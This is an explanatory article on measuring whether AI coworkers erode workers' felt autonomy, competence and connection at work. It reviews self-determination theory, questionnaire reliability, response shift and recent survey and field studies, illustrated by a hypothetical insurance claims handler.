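# Measuring whether AI coworkers erode human autonomy and competence at work

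## What does it mean for an AI coworker to erode autonomy or competence?

An AI coworker is an AI assistant or agent that does part of a person's job alongside them, from answering questions to completing whole tasks. An employer can fairly easily measure what a team produces with one, but it is harder to tell whether the people in the team still direct their own work, keep up the skills it requires, and care about doing it. Psychologists have long studied such questions with self-determination theory, a theory of motivation based on the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. However, the theory is about what people feel, and how autonomous and competent a person feels may not match the choices and skill she actually has.

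A hypothetical claims handler at an insurance company used to read each file, decide whether the policy covered the damage, settle on a sum and write to the customer. Now an AI agent reads the file, proposes the sum and drafts the letter, and she checks the result and sends it. Four things about her may have changed. The first is her felt autonomy, which is whether she experiences the work as her own doing. The second is her discretion, meaning the choices she can actually make, such as raising the sum without a supervisor's signature or leaving a difficult file until the afternoon. The third is her felt competence, her sense of being good at the job. The fourth is her unaided skill, which would show if the system were down and she had to settle a claim from the file alone.

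A worker's discretion and skill need not change in step with how free and capable she feels. If the company forbids her to depart from the proposed sum by more than a tenth, she has less discretion, but she may feel freer because she always hated haggling and thinks the limit fair. If customers like the new letters and thank her for them, she may feel more capable, even though she hasn't been asked to spot a padded repair estimate by herself in months and may be losing that skill.

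The example is modest by the standards of late 2026. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that 46% of US workers were using general-purpose AI in mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024. In February 2026 they judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. The strongest agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As agents finish longer tasks, the worker does less of the work herself, and more of her job becomes setting tasks and judging results.

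### The three needs

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who founded self-determination theory, define a need in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits* (2000) as an innate psychological nutriment, something a person must have to grow and stay well. They exclude greed and dominance, which earlier psychologists had counted as needs, because plenty of people thrive without possessions or power. They argue that nobody thrives without autonomy, competence and relatedness, whether or not they say they value them. *Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the three as feelings of volition, mastery and connection. Deci and Ryan also claim that satisfying only one or two is not enough. If they are right, an employer cannot defend a tool that takes away staff's sense of autonomy by pointing out that it makes them feel competent.

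The needs matter because they affect the kind of motivation a person has. Hagger and McAnally Star (2026), in *Self-Determination Theory and Workplace Outcomes*, distinguish autonomous motivation, which comes from interest or a person's own values, from controlled motivation, which comes from rewards, obligation or pressure from someone in authority. Gagné and colleagues distinguish six types. The lowest is amotivation, the lack of any reason to act. The claims handler shows external regulation if she clears files for the bonus, and introjected regulation if she clears them because she would be ashamed to fall behind. Both are controlled. She shows identified regulation if she thinks that a quick, fair settlement matters to people with flooded kitchens, and integrated regulation if that conviction has become part of who she is. She has intrinsic motivation if she finds the work itself interesting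 or enjoyable, for example because she likes working out what must have happened from photographs and an invoice.

An AI that takes over the problem-solving in a task would take away a worker's enjoyment of it, but she might still believe the work matters and so have a good reason to do it well. In the research that Gagné and colleagues review, motivation based on this kind of belief, called identified regulation, accounts for performance better than enjoyment does. A worker who no longer enjoys a task may therefore still be motivated to do it.

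The word "autonomy" causes the most confusion because many people take it to mean independence or self-reliance. Deci and Ryan use it to mean volition. A person acts autonomously when she endorses what she is doing, whoever suggested it and however much help she has. In a passage reproduced on the website Farnam Street, Deci describes independence as not relying on others for support, and autonomy as acting with a sense of volition and choice. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) names heteronomy (regulation without self-endorsement), not dependence, as the opposite of autonomy. *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* tested the distinction with 559 people in four cultures, predicting that well-being in each would depend on how autonomously people took part in their own culture's practices. Among Chinese adolescents, the degree of independent decision-making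 was not in itself significantly related to well-being or to satisfaction of the three needs.

A claims handler who hands her letters over to the AI loses no autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense if she thinks it drafts well and would rather spend the hour on the phone with customers. A colleague who writes every letter himself because his manager distrusts the software and forbids it is less autonomous than she is.

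Ryan and Deci, the founders of self-determination theory, meant it to be about experience. In *Self-Determination Theory* (2017), they define the self "first and foremost, phenomenologically", meaning from the inside, and argue that the perception of being controlled is what undermines a worker's initiative. This causal claim is plausible, and it makes the theory useful for predicting whether the handler will keep making an effort. But the theory is poorly suited to measuring how much authority she has left, because a restriction she never notices doesn't change her perceptions. The usual questionnaires have limits even as measures of experienced autonomy. Bradshaw and Ryan, in *Autonomy Deeply Considered*, think a few items often assess autonomy effectively but cannot capture its full breadth.

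### Autonomy as a capacity

Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. In their account, it has two sides, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are her own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency means that she has the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out her choices. Competence, by which they mean understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both, because someone who does not understand her situation can neither endorse her reasons on good grounds nor act on them effectively. They add, from self-determination theory, that a sense of ownership over one's actions also matters.

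The two accounts have less in common than their shared vocabulary suggests. Deci and Ryan treat competence as a need, alongside autonomy, that a person satisfies by feeling effective. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an ability that autonomy depends on, so a claims handler who can no longer judge a claim has lost some autonomy, however good she feels about her work. The accounts also differ on authenticity. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and the opinions in their text and their own opinions both shifted towards those the model suggested. Such a writer would presumably endorse every sentence and report full volition. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether the shift came from something like manipulation or from ordinary persuasion, and the finding alone does not show which.

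Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in interactions between people and AI. This is less of an obstacle in workplace studies than it sounds, because felt autonomy and discretion call for different evidence anyway. Researchers can learn about felt autonomy by asking workers, and about discretion by examining what the rules and software let workers do.

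### What technology does to each need

Technology's effect on each of the three needs depends largely on which tasks it takes over, how much control it leaves to the worker, and whether the employer consults and trains the staff who will use it.

Software can give people more choice over when and where they work, and workers in factories whose machines form a single network can have varied jobs and considerable latitude. Employers can also use software to reduce latitude, for example by prescribing a delivery driver's route and rating him on whether he follows it. Home-care nurses lost latitude in a subtler way. Algorithms estimated a standard time for each act of care, and the allocation system used those estimates to assign the nurses more patients a day, so they had to spend less time talking with patients. Close monitoring tends to lower autonomous motivation, though it does less harm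 where employees have a say in its design. For the claims handler, the relevant details would be whether she can reject a draft without giving a reason and whether anyone counts how often she does.

A machine can increase people's competence by taking over repetitive work and leaving them the harder problems, or by giving them prompt, informative feedback. Gagné and colleagues mention a finding that outsmarting an imperfect robot makes work more meaningful. But a machine may instead take the difficult work and leave people the leftover tasks, or take away the practice that maintains their skills. Pilots of highly automated aircraft can lose some of their manual flying skill. Trainee surgeons got fewer challenging tasks and learned less in hospitals that brought in surgical robots with only efficiency in mind. Feedback can also fail if the algorithm that scores a worker keeps changing, because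 what she learned last month about doing well no longer applies.

We would need separate evidence to conclude that the trainee surgeons also felt less competent, because a trainee who has watched two hundred smooth operations might feel ready to perform one.

Software undermines relatedness, the need to feel connected to and cared about by other people, when it replaces contact with a supervisor or ranks colleagues against each other. Communication tools can also hold a scattered team together. The effect of an AI coworker is more complicated because people treat it partly as a person. Gagné and colleagues suggest that the habit of seeing human traits in machines may itself come from the needs for competence and relatedness. This habit raises trust, but it can also make people feel less secure in their jobs, since a humanlike robot invites comparison. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding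 that some people unintentionally form relationships with AI systems while getting work done. In 2000, the theory's founders had no reason to ask whether such relationships help meet the need that colleagues used to meet.

Most of this evidence comes from robots, remote work and the algorithms that manage gig workers, and it may not carry over to an AI that does part of the job. Gagné and colleagues mapped 1,192 articles on self-determination theory at work and still list the effect of AI within a task on workers' psychological needs as a topic for future research. Their search ended in March 2024, which was early for field studies of AI assistants.

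Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, usually through lack of practice, and is a risk for the handler with fifteen years of experience. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it, and is a risk for the trainee. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Work engagement is a lasting state of energy, dedication and absorption in one's work, and it can decline even if the person's skills are intact.

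### When feeling and skill disagree

Felt competence and unaided skill can each be high or low, which gives four combinations.

| Felt competence | Unaided skill | The claims handler | How anyone would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Keeps her judgement sharp by checking drafts, and knows it | Both a questionnaire and a test would confirm it |
| Low | High | Thinks the AI outclasses her, though she could still do the job well | A questionnaire; a test would then reassure her |
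| Low | Low | Knows she has lost the knack | A questionnaire, or her own request for training |
| High | Low | Takes the good letters as proof of her own ability | A test without the AI, an outage, or a costly mistake |

Unhappy workers can be hard to spot. Hunger makes people look harder for food, but Deci and Ryan observe that people whose psychological needs go unmet often adapt and stop trying to meet them. A handler who feels useless may go quiet, though she can still tell someone who asks her in confidence.

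The handler with high confidence and low skill isn't aware of a problem to report. In the theory's terms, her need for competence is satisfied, so she answers the staff survey cheerfully and sees no reason to practise. Her manager sees the good letters and sound settlements she produces with the AI, but can't tell from the files how much of the work is hers. Her skill declines gradually over many files, while the results on which she bases her opinion of herself stay as good or improve.

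Her loss of judgement matters even if the AI is always available and does the job well, because the company still relies on her to catch the AI's mistakes. This concern would not apply if the company had taken her out of the process altogether. To catch a wrong settlement, she needs much the same judgement she would need to make a right one. Without it, she approves the errors along with everything else, and nobody notices them until a customer complains or an auditor reopens the file.

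## How are the three needs measured, and what do the scores predict?

Psychologists measure the three needs with questionnaires. Employees rate how much they agree with short statements about their work, and researchers average the answers into a score for each need. This method suits a theory about experience, but the scores are evidence only of how autonomous and competent employees feel, because nobody checks them against the rules of the job or the quality of the work.

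The Work-related Basic Need Satisfaction scale has 18 statements, six for each need, rated on a five-point scale from total disagreement to total agreement. Van den Broeck, Vansteenkiste and colleagues developed it with 1,185 Dutch-speaking employees, including university researchers and call-centre agents, in *Capturing autonomy, competence, and relatedness at work* (2010). "I feel like I can be myself at my job" counts towards autonomy, "I really master my tasks at my job" towards competence, and "At work, I feel part of a group" towards relatedness. Agreeing with any of the eight negative statements, such as "At work, I often feel like I have to follow other people's commands", lowers the score, so people who agree with everything don't score high.

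Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. Across the four groups of employees, it averaged 0.81 for autonomy, 0.85 for competence and 0.82 for relatedness, which is respectable for six questions per need.

Van den Broeck and colleagues also asked some of the employees about task autonomy, which is roughly how much discretion they think they have ("I can decide for my own which task I execute"). Felt autonomy correlated with task autonomy at 0.45 in a human-resources company and 0.47 in a call centre. The two measures share only about a fifth of their variation, so felt autonomy is a poor guide to how much a person can decide. Its link to actual discretion may be even weaker, because the same people answered both sets of questions at one sitting.

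The competence score has a similar gap. In the human-resources company, people whose jobs used more of their skills felt more competent (a correlation of 0.32). In the call centre the correlation was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Van den Broeck and colleagues suggest that new tasks may be too demanding for some people to feel mastery. If so, people could feel just as competent, or more so, in an easier job that uses fewer of their skills.

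Tiffin, Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Capturing autonomy, competence, and relatedness at work*, ran the first formal test of an English version, with 141 staff of a large mental-health provider in the UK. A statistical model with three separate factors, one per need, fitted the answers well, and adding a general factor improved the fit modestly. In the model with the general factor, an answer about competence partly reflects how competent the person feels and partly how well the job meets her needs overall. The sample was small, and most statements still carried information about their own need. Tiffin and colleagues conclude that the total score is a reasonable summary and that the three separate scores help to diagnose what is wrong.

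When assessing an AI coworker's effects, the separate scores matter more than the total. If an agent makes a claims handler feel more effective but less free, her total may not change. The general factor also means that a rise in all three scores after a new tool arrives may not be due to the tool, because staff may simply be happier with their employer that month.

### Why frustration has its own score

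A job can fail to meet a need or actively work against it. Having few choices leaves the need for autonomy unmet, while a manager who forces an employee to do a task in a particular way works against that need. For competence, the same difference exists between lacking a skill and hearing that one will never be any good. Researchers call actively working against a need "need frustration", and they expect it to do more harm than a lack of satisfaction.

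*The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Need Frustration at Work Scale* (Olafsen, Halvari and Frølund, 2021) adapts a widely used general questionnaire to measure need satisfaction and frustration at work. The adapted version has four satisfaction statements and four frustration statements for each need, rated from 1 to 7. "I feel pressured to do many of the things I do at work" measures autonomy frustration, and "I seriously doubt whether I can do things well at work" measures competence frustration. Average reliabilities for the six scores were between 0.86 and 0.89.

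The questionnaire was tested on 1,432 workers in three Norwegian groups and one American group. In every group, a six-factor model that separated satisfaction from frustration for each need fitted the answers better than a three-factor model. Satisfaction and frustration of the same need correlated at about −0.6, whereas exact opposites would correlate at −1. Frustration predicted controlled motivation better than satisfaction did, although the pattern varied between groups.

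Van den Broeck and colleagues had reached a different conclusion. In their data, the positive and negative statements about each need correlated between −0.87 and −0.98, so they treated satisfaction and frustration as opposite ends of one scale. They had written the negative statements to capture frustration, partly to find out whether it is separate from satisfaction. The disagreement may still come partly from wording. Agreeing with "I don't really mix with other people at my job" mainly means that a need is unmet, whereas agreeing with the matching statement from Olafsen and colleagues means feeling excluded by the group. An employer who is unsure which view is right should still score satisfaction and frustration separately, because doing so adds only a few questions. Suppose one handler's agent leaves her little to decide, and another handler must justify to a supervisor every departure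 from the agent's figure. Both might give lukewarm answers about having choices, but the second is more likely to report pressure, and she needs a different remedy.

### Motivation and engagement

Researchers usually measure the kinds of motivation by asking people why they put effort into their jobs. In the Multidimensional Work Motivation Scale, employees rate a list of reasons from 1 to 7. "Because what I do in my work is exciting" reflects intrinsic motivation. Other reasons concern personal significance (identified regulation), proving something to oneself (introjected regulation), and money or other people's approval (external regulation). Researchers often combine the answers into two scores, one for autonomous and one for controlled motivation.

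Researchers usually measure work engagement with the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale, in which people report how often they have experiences such as "At my work, I feel bursting with energy". That item measures vigour. Many studies, including those of Olafsen and colleagues, use only the vigour items and leave out those on dedication and absorption. Measuring vigour alone could mislead in a study of AI, because a tool that removes tiring routine might leave people with more energy but less absorption in their work.

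### What the scores predict

Hagger and McAnally Star combined 192 studies with 93,552 participants to test the theory's account of how work affects people. According to the theory, employees who think their managers and colleagues support their needs have those needs satisfied, and so have more autonomous motivation. With that motivation, they are more engaged, perform better, feel better and are less likely to burn out or leave.

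The links are standardised coefficients, so the 0.72 between need support and need satisfaction means that employees one standard deviation higher on support are, on average, 0.72 standard deviations higher on satisfaction. The coefficient between need satisfaction and autonomous motivation was 0.58, and the one between autonomous motivation and good outcomes was 0.36. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the whole chain from need support to good outcomes, 0.72 × 0.58 × 0.36 ≈ 0.15.

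Overall, need support was linked to good outcomes at 0.59, but only about a quarter of this association ran through needs and motivation. The remaining 0.44 was a direct link. Supportive managers may help in ways that the theory leaves out, such as getting people the equipment they need. Or perhaps people who like their manager give favourable answers to everything.

In a more detailed version of the model, Hagger and McAnally Star analyzed each need and each kind of motivation separately. Of the three needs, felt competence had the strongest links to identified regulation (0.52) and intrinsic motivation (0.32, against 0.25 for autonomy). The table gives the links from each kind of motivation to five outcomes, with an asterisk beside coefficients that could plausibly be zero.

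| Reason for effort | Engagement | Performance | Well-being | Burnout | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic (interest) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Identified (personal value) | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.70 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| Introjected (guilt, pride) | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.32 | 0.17* | 0.52 |
| External (reward, pressure) | 0.11* | 0.13 | −0.02* | 0.33 | 0.07* |

The theory implies that controlled motivation goes with worse work, but as a single score it had almost no link to good outcomes such as engagement and performance (0.04, which could plausibly be zero). It did go with burnout and turnover (0.28). External regulation had a slight positive link to performance. An employer who looks only at output could therefore overlook pressure that is wearing people out.

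The row for introjected regulation, which looks like an exception, deserves less weight than the others. Its coefficients are adjusted for the other kinds of motivation. Before that adjustment, introjection had no clear link to engagement or performance and was associated with slightly less burnout.

In 157 of the 192 studies, people answered all the questions on one occasion, so the data cannot show which factor came first. Engaged employees may feel competent because they are engaged, and a good week may improve every answer at once. Almost all the outcomes, including most performance ratings, are also self-reported. A link between felt competence and self-rated performance shows little more than that people who think they are good at their jobs also think they do them well. Hagger and McAnally Star decline to recommend workplace changes based on their results, and they note that other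 causal orders could fit the data. The links also varied a good deal between studies, and the association between support and good outcomes was stronger among corporate employees than among teachers and health workers.

Most studies in this field rely on what employees report about themselves, but for the call centre, Van den Broeck and colleagues also had the personnel manager's report of who was still employed six months after the survey. Of the 261 agents, 80 had left. Agents with higher autonomy scores had much lower odds of leaving (odds ratio 0.37, where 1 would mean no difference), while competence and relatedness scores did not predict who left. Among the mental-health staff, autonomy was again the need most closely linked to what people expected to happen, especially whether they thought they would soon need sick leave for stress. An employer worried about losing staff should therefore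 watch the autonomy score most closely, even if an AI coworker is making everyone feel more competent.

### Whether better treatment raises the scores

Some researchers have answered the objection about causation by training managers to support their employees' needs and then surveying the employees. The training covers habits such as offering choices, giving reasons for requests, acknowledging complaints and avoiding language that pressures people.

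*Interventions to support autonomy, competence, and relatedness needs in organizations* (Slemp, Lee and Mossman, 2021) reviews ten field studies with 2,337 participants. Most of the studies trained managers, a few trained employees directly, and one changed how a university organised its work. Seven had mostly favourable results, two had mixed results and one found no change. Only three were randomised, and Slemp and colleagues judged the risk of bias moderate or high in all ten.

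Training managers to support autonomy changed the managers' ratings of themselves more than it changed their employees' answers. In a randomised experiment by Hardré and Reeve, ten managers received two hours of training while ten others waited. Afterwards, the trained managers rated their own support for autonomy 0.71 to 2.13 standard deviations higher, depending on the question. Five weeks later, their employees had improved by about 0.4 standard deviations in autonomous motivation and engagement. The employees' answers are better evidence, because the managers were describing their own behaviour just after a course on how they ought to behave. In a larger, non-randomised study of local-government managers, Tafvelin and colleagues found no change in the managers' support for needs. The trained managers' employees lost energy over the period, while those in the comparison group did not.

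Later studies report more encouraging results, but their evidence is no stronger. In *How supervisors can support employees' needs and motivation* (2022), Kaabomeir, Mazhari and colleagues trained 15 supervisors and found that their employees' need satisfaction and autonomous motivation rose while controlled motivation fell. *Understand the Changes in Motivation at Work* (2025) describes a one-day workshop for 22 managers in a Canadian government agency. Six weeks later, 61 of their subordinates reported more need satisfaction and less frustration. This study had no control group, so other events at the agency between the two surveys could explain the change.

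Judging by the experiments, need scores probably respond to how managers treat people, though only modestly and not every time. That is useful for a study of AI, because a questionnaire can detect harm only if its scores change when people are treated differently. But a change in the scores won't necessarily lead to a change in the quality of the work, and no one in these studies was working with an AI coworker.

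### Why the scores can judge groups but not individuals

Even a good questionnaire gives slightly different results when the same person fills it in twice. Suppose that scores for one need have a standard deviation of 0.8 points among the staff and a reliability of 0.80, a little below the averages for the 18-item scale. The typical error in one person's score is then

0.8 × √(1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.36 points.

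A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, so its typical error is √2 times that of a single score, or 0.51 points. If the person has not changed, 95% of these differences will fall within 1.96 × 0.51 points, or about one point, in either direction.

A threshold of about one point is large on a five-point scale. If the claims handler's autonomy score falls from 3.8 to 3.1 after the agent arrives, noise alone could explain it. To pass the threshold, she would have to move about one step on all six statements. With a reliability of 0.85, the threshold falls only to 0.86 points. The true threshold is probably higher, because the published reliabilities measure how well the answers agree with one another at a single sitting and don't account for people's good and bad days. Tiffin and colleagues reached a similar result by another method, estimating that all 18 statements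 together could sort their respondents into almost three distinguishable levels, roughly low, middle and high.

A manager who helps the staff with the lowest scores can also wrongly conclude that the help worked, because very low scores tend to rise on their own. If the average score is 3.5 and someone scores 2.0, part of that gap is probably chance. With a reliability of 0.80, the best guess for that person's next score is 2.3, even if the manager does nothing.

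Changes are easier to judge for groups than for individuals, because random errors largely cancel. The measurement error is 0.51 points for one person's change but about 0.05 for the average change among 100 employees, so a shift of more than 0.1 in that average is probably not just noise in the questionnaire. People also react differently to the same tool, which adds some uncertainty. But if the AI changes how most employees understand the questions, their errors will go in the same direction, and surveying more of them won't help.

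### What the answers mean once an AI shares the work

The competence statements do not specify whether employees should imagine working with the AI or without it. A claims handler whose agent reads the file and drafts the letter may strongly agree that she masters her tasks. She may be right about the tasks as she now does them, or she may be giving herself credit for the agent's work, and her answer would be the same in either case. An employer could reduce the ambiguity by presenting each statement twice, once about working with the AI and once about working without it. The second answer would still be only her opinion, and she may not have worked without the agent for months.

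The autonomy statements can also miss a loss of autonomy to an AI agent. Agreeing that one must follow "other people's commands" lowers the score, but a handler who accepts the agent's figure all day isn't obeying a person. She could truthfully disagree with the statement and score higher than she did when a supervisor set her limits, even if she now decides less.

The scores are also harder to interpret because the AI may change the standard by which people judge themselves. Health researchers call this response shift, and have studied it because patients' ideas of good health change as they live with an illness. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* describes a person who rated their chronic pain at about 7 out of 10, then rated the same pain at 5 after experiencing the worse pain of a kidney stone.

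The idea of response shift came from research on organisational change before it was used in medicine. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces it to 1976, when Golembiewski separated changes in how people use a scale from changes in what they think the question is about. Howard and colleagues coined the term in 1979, after a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the course had helped. The researchers suspected that the course had raised participants' standards.

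*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes three forms, and all of them could affect the claims handler:

- **Recalibration** is a change in her internal standard. After watching an agent summarise a long file in seconds, she might rate her own mastery at 3 where she used to rate it at 4, though she is as good as ever.
- **Reprioritisation** is a change in which parts of the job count most. She might start to judge herself mainly on how many files she clears, and care less about whether she can spot a padded repair estimate.
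- **Reconceptualisation** is a change in what she thinks the job is. Being good at it might come to mean giving the agent clear instructions and checking what it produces.

These shifts are not always mistakes. If the company wants her to supervise an agent, her new idea of competence may be more accurate than the old one. But then her scores before and after measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much better or worse she has become.

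Using staff who are still waiting for the AI as a control group removes the effects of events that both groups go through, such as a reorganisation or a bad winter. Response shift remains, because only the staff with the AI have had reason to change their standards.

Researchers have two partial remedies. The first is to test whether the statements relate to one another in the same way before and after, as Olafsen and colleagues did when comparing Norwegian and American workers. This could reveal that a handler's idea of the job has changed, if the change affected which answers go together. It would probably miss a change of standard that shifted all the answers equally, because that looks the same as a real change in how competent people feel.

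The other remedy is the "then-test" that Howard and colleagues proposed. Employees answer the questions about the present, then immediately answer them again about the time before the AI arrived, so that they judge both periods by the same standard. Suppose the handler scored 4.0 before the agent arrived and scores 4.0 now, but looking back she rates her earlier self 3.4. By the then-test, her felt competence has risen by 0.6, which did not show up in the original comparison because her standards rose too. However, the method relies on memory, and someone who believes that the tool has improved her may remember having been worse than she was.

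The then-test can only correct a measure of how competent she feels. To find out whether she could still settle a claim herself, the company will have to give her one to settle without the agent.

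## Do workers who use AI report more or less autonomy, competence and connection?

Surveys of people who use AI at work have mixed results. In most of them, heavier users report feeling freer, more capable or more engaged than lighter users. But *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* (Wang and Li, 2026) surveyed the same 313 employees twice and found that heavier users later enjoyed their work slightly less and doubted their own effectiveness more. Interviews have also revealed strains that the questionnaires rarely cover. None of the surveys tested workers' skills without AI or measured how much discretion they had.

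### Autonomy

*When Healthcare Professionals Use AI* (2025) is the most direct survey of the three needs among AI users. In February 2024, 280 staff at Chinese hospitals who already worked with medical AI rated how much they depended on it. A month later they rated how well their needs were met when they worked with it. Staff who relied on AI more reported more autonomy, with a standardised coefficient of 0.27 after adjustment for age, gender, education and time in the job. The link is modest, as AI use alone accounted for less than 7% of the variation in felt autonomy.

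Staff rated their autonomy on statements such as "I can still follow my own approach to diagnosis and treatment". Someone who agrees is saying that the AI has not got in her way, but not that it has given her more freedom. The result may also depend on how doctors used the tools. Radiologists often read a scan themselves before consulting the AI, so they had already formed a view when they saw its answer. A claims handler whose agent proposes a sum before she opens the file would see its answer before forming her own view.

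The link between AI use and autonomy was weaker among hospital staff with more complex jobs, and above a complexity rating of about 3.8 out of 5 it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The paper's explanation is that medical AI helped less with difficult cases. If so, the result may already be out of date, because AI systems have improved a great deal since early 2024. Better systems could give doctors more help with difficult cases, or take over the work in which doctors most use their own judgement.

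Sun, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword Effects of Teacher–AI Collaboration on Work Engagement*, surveyed 468 teachers at ten universities in Guangdong three times, at two-week intervals. Teachers who worked more closely with AI reported more energy and attention for their job, but also more alienation from it, agreeing more with statements such as "I feel less emotionally connected to my daily teaching work". Overall, they were more engaged. Sun and colleagues suggest that teachers who use AI in lesson design and assessment may come to feel that their own judgement counts for less. That is plausible, but they did not ask about autonomy, competence or connection, so their data cannot confirm it.

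The alienation was weaker among teachers who rated themselves as skilled with generative AI. This might be a reason to train people before giving them the tools. But teachers who rate their AI skills highly may simply be confident about their work in general.

Employees have less choice when their employer presses them to use AI. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI. The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and published a maturity model that staff used to assess their own use of AI. Interviewees reported feeling anxious about answering for code they had not written and had to work to understand. They also said they felt less like craftspeople, less satisfied, more mentally burdened and distressed about the future.

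Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI itself, and both light and heavy users experienced its downsides. Some staff regained a sense of control by deliberately checking the AI's work or keeping routines to preserve their skills, while others resigned themselves to the change. The interviews took place at one company, so they cannot establish how common these experiences are, but they show that a worker can accept a tool, use it every day and still feel that the job is less her own. A question about willingness to use AI would miss this.

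AI may also be moving into the tasks that people value most for the freedom they offer. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers to rate 171 tasks they knew well. Workers associated the tasks that AI could plausibly perform or greatly speed up with more creativity, happiness and freedom than the others, contrary to the common assumption that AI mainly takes over tedious work. But they rated the tasks themselves, not the experience of doing them with AI, and a writer who loves drafting might love it just as much with AI's help.

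### Competence

In the hospital survey, the link between AI use and felt competence was 0.33, a little stronger than the link with autonomy. Zhang, Zhang and Dong (2026), in *Dual pathways of generative AI use*, found a similar pattern among 541 employees of Chinese high-technology firms. Those who used generative AI more were more confident about taking on work beyond their job descriptions, but less sure what their jobs now were. The claims handler, too, might feel able to handle commercial policies with the agent's help while wondering which duties are still hers.

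Wang and Li found the opposite. Employees who used AI more at the first survey had more doubts about their competence and achievements at work a month later, even after adjustment for the doubts they started with. The coefficient was 0.30, about as large as the one for competence in the hospitals. Wang and Li measured these doubts with the part of a burnout questionnaire that covers reduced professional efficacy.

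The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The hospital staff rated how capable they felt when collaborating with AI, whereas Wang and Li's employees rated their effectiveness at work as a whole. A person can feel capable with the AI's help and still feel that she is achieving less herself. Knowledge workers described this separation in focus groups for *You Don't Have To Use What The AI Suggests* (Frenzel-Piasentin et al., 2026). They said that AI made them more productive and helped them learn, but some also reported dependence on it and a loss of skill. The paper introduces the term "competence authenticity" for the problem that AI separates how well people perform from how much mastery they feel.

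*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble that measured both performance and confidence. The first version covered 776 professionals, and the published version covers 791. Between May and July 2024, the participants spent a day developing product ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on GPT-4. Expert judges, who did not know which proposals had involved AI, scored proposals from individuals with AI 0.37 standard deviations higher than proposals from individuals without it.

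The people with AI were nonetheless 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth. This lower confidence could mean that they did not feel the good work was theirs. But the researchers had not told participants that some groups had no AI, so those who had it may have assumed that everyone did and that the competition was stiffer. They may also have had reason to be cautious, since they picked the best of their own five initial ideas about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI.

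In this experiment, participants felt less competent even though the quality of their work rose. It was a one-day workshop, so it cannot show whether this feeling lasts, or whether people who produce good work with AI for a year start to credit themselves for it.

### Connection to other people

In the hospital survey, AI use was linked most strongly to relatedness (0.36), but the relatedness questions were about the AI. Staff rated statements such as "I feel as if it cares for and supports me like a colleague". Heavier users may therefore have felt better supported by the software without feeling any closer to the people on the ward. It is still unclear whether software can meet a need for other people.

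Watermann, Lermer and Kubowitsch (2026), in *From AI use to positive functioning*, surveyed 379 employees, most of them young and with little work experience. Those who trusted AI more also reported more autonomy, more competence and a closer connection to the technology. But none of the three was associated with higher well-being or engagement at work. General workplace research does find such associations. The difference may be because the survey asked about needs during AI use, which may be only a small part of the working day.

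People often read the Procter & Gamble experiment as evidence that AI can replace a colleague's companionship. Participants rated their enthusiasm, energy and excitement before and after the task. The table shows how much each group's ratings changed, in standard deviations, compared with those of people working alone without AI.

| Group | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.27 | +0.14 (could plausibly be zero) |
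| Alone with AI | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Pair with AI | +0.64 | −0.24 |

People working alone with AI thus enjoyed the day at least as much as pairs without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* concludes that AI can fill part of the social and motivational role of a teammate, but the ratings don't establish this, because nobody asked participants whether they felt connected to, or cared about by, anyone. Excitement about a new tool would produce the same scores, and it may wear off. The paper also notes that friction between colleagues can lead to better ideas, so a smoother day may not be better in the long run.

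Evidence about contact between colleagues is mixed. HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) summarises a randomised field experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams, in which some staff received an AI system customised with their firm's own knowledge. These staff became more central in their colleagues' networks for collaborating and sharing knowledge, and they were more satisfied. Colleagues began to seek out specialists in particular. At Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, an internal report described staff asking Claude questions they once would have asked colleagues. One engineer, quoted in Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker*, liked working with people and found it "sad that I 'need' them less now".

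An AI tool may reduce conversation between coworkers by answering their questions, or increase it by making a person's expertise more useful. If so, a single average across workplaces would not be very informative. Contact is also different from connection. A specialist who fields twice as many questions has more contact with colleagues, but she may feel more harried than cared about. The summary of the field experiment advises firms to manage overload in these networks.

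AI might also leave people lonelier at work. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'* reports that researchers have identified four ways AI could damage ties between colleagues. Tasks may shift away from collaboration, social skills may weaken because AI is easier to deal with than colleagues, and trust may suffer when people no longer need to ask one another for help. One participant also described a "false friendship" with AI, which the researchers connect with a deeper kind of loneliness. These mechanisms are plausible, but that does not show how often the harm occurs.

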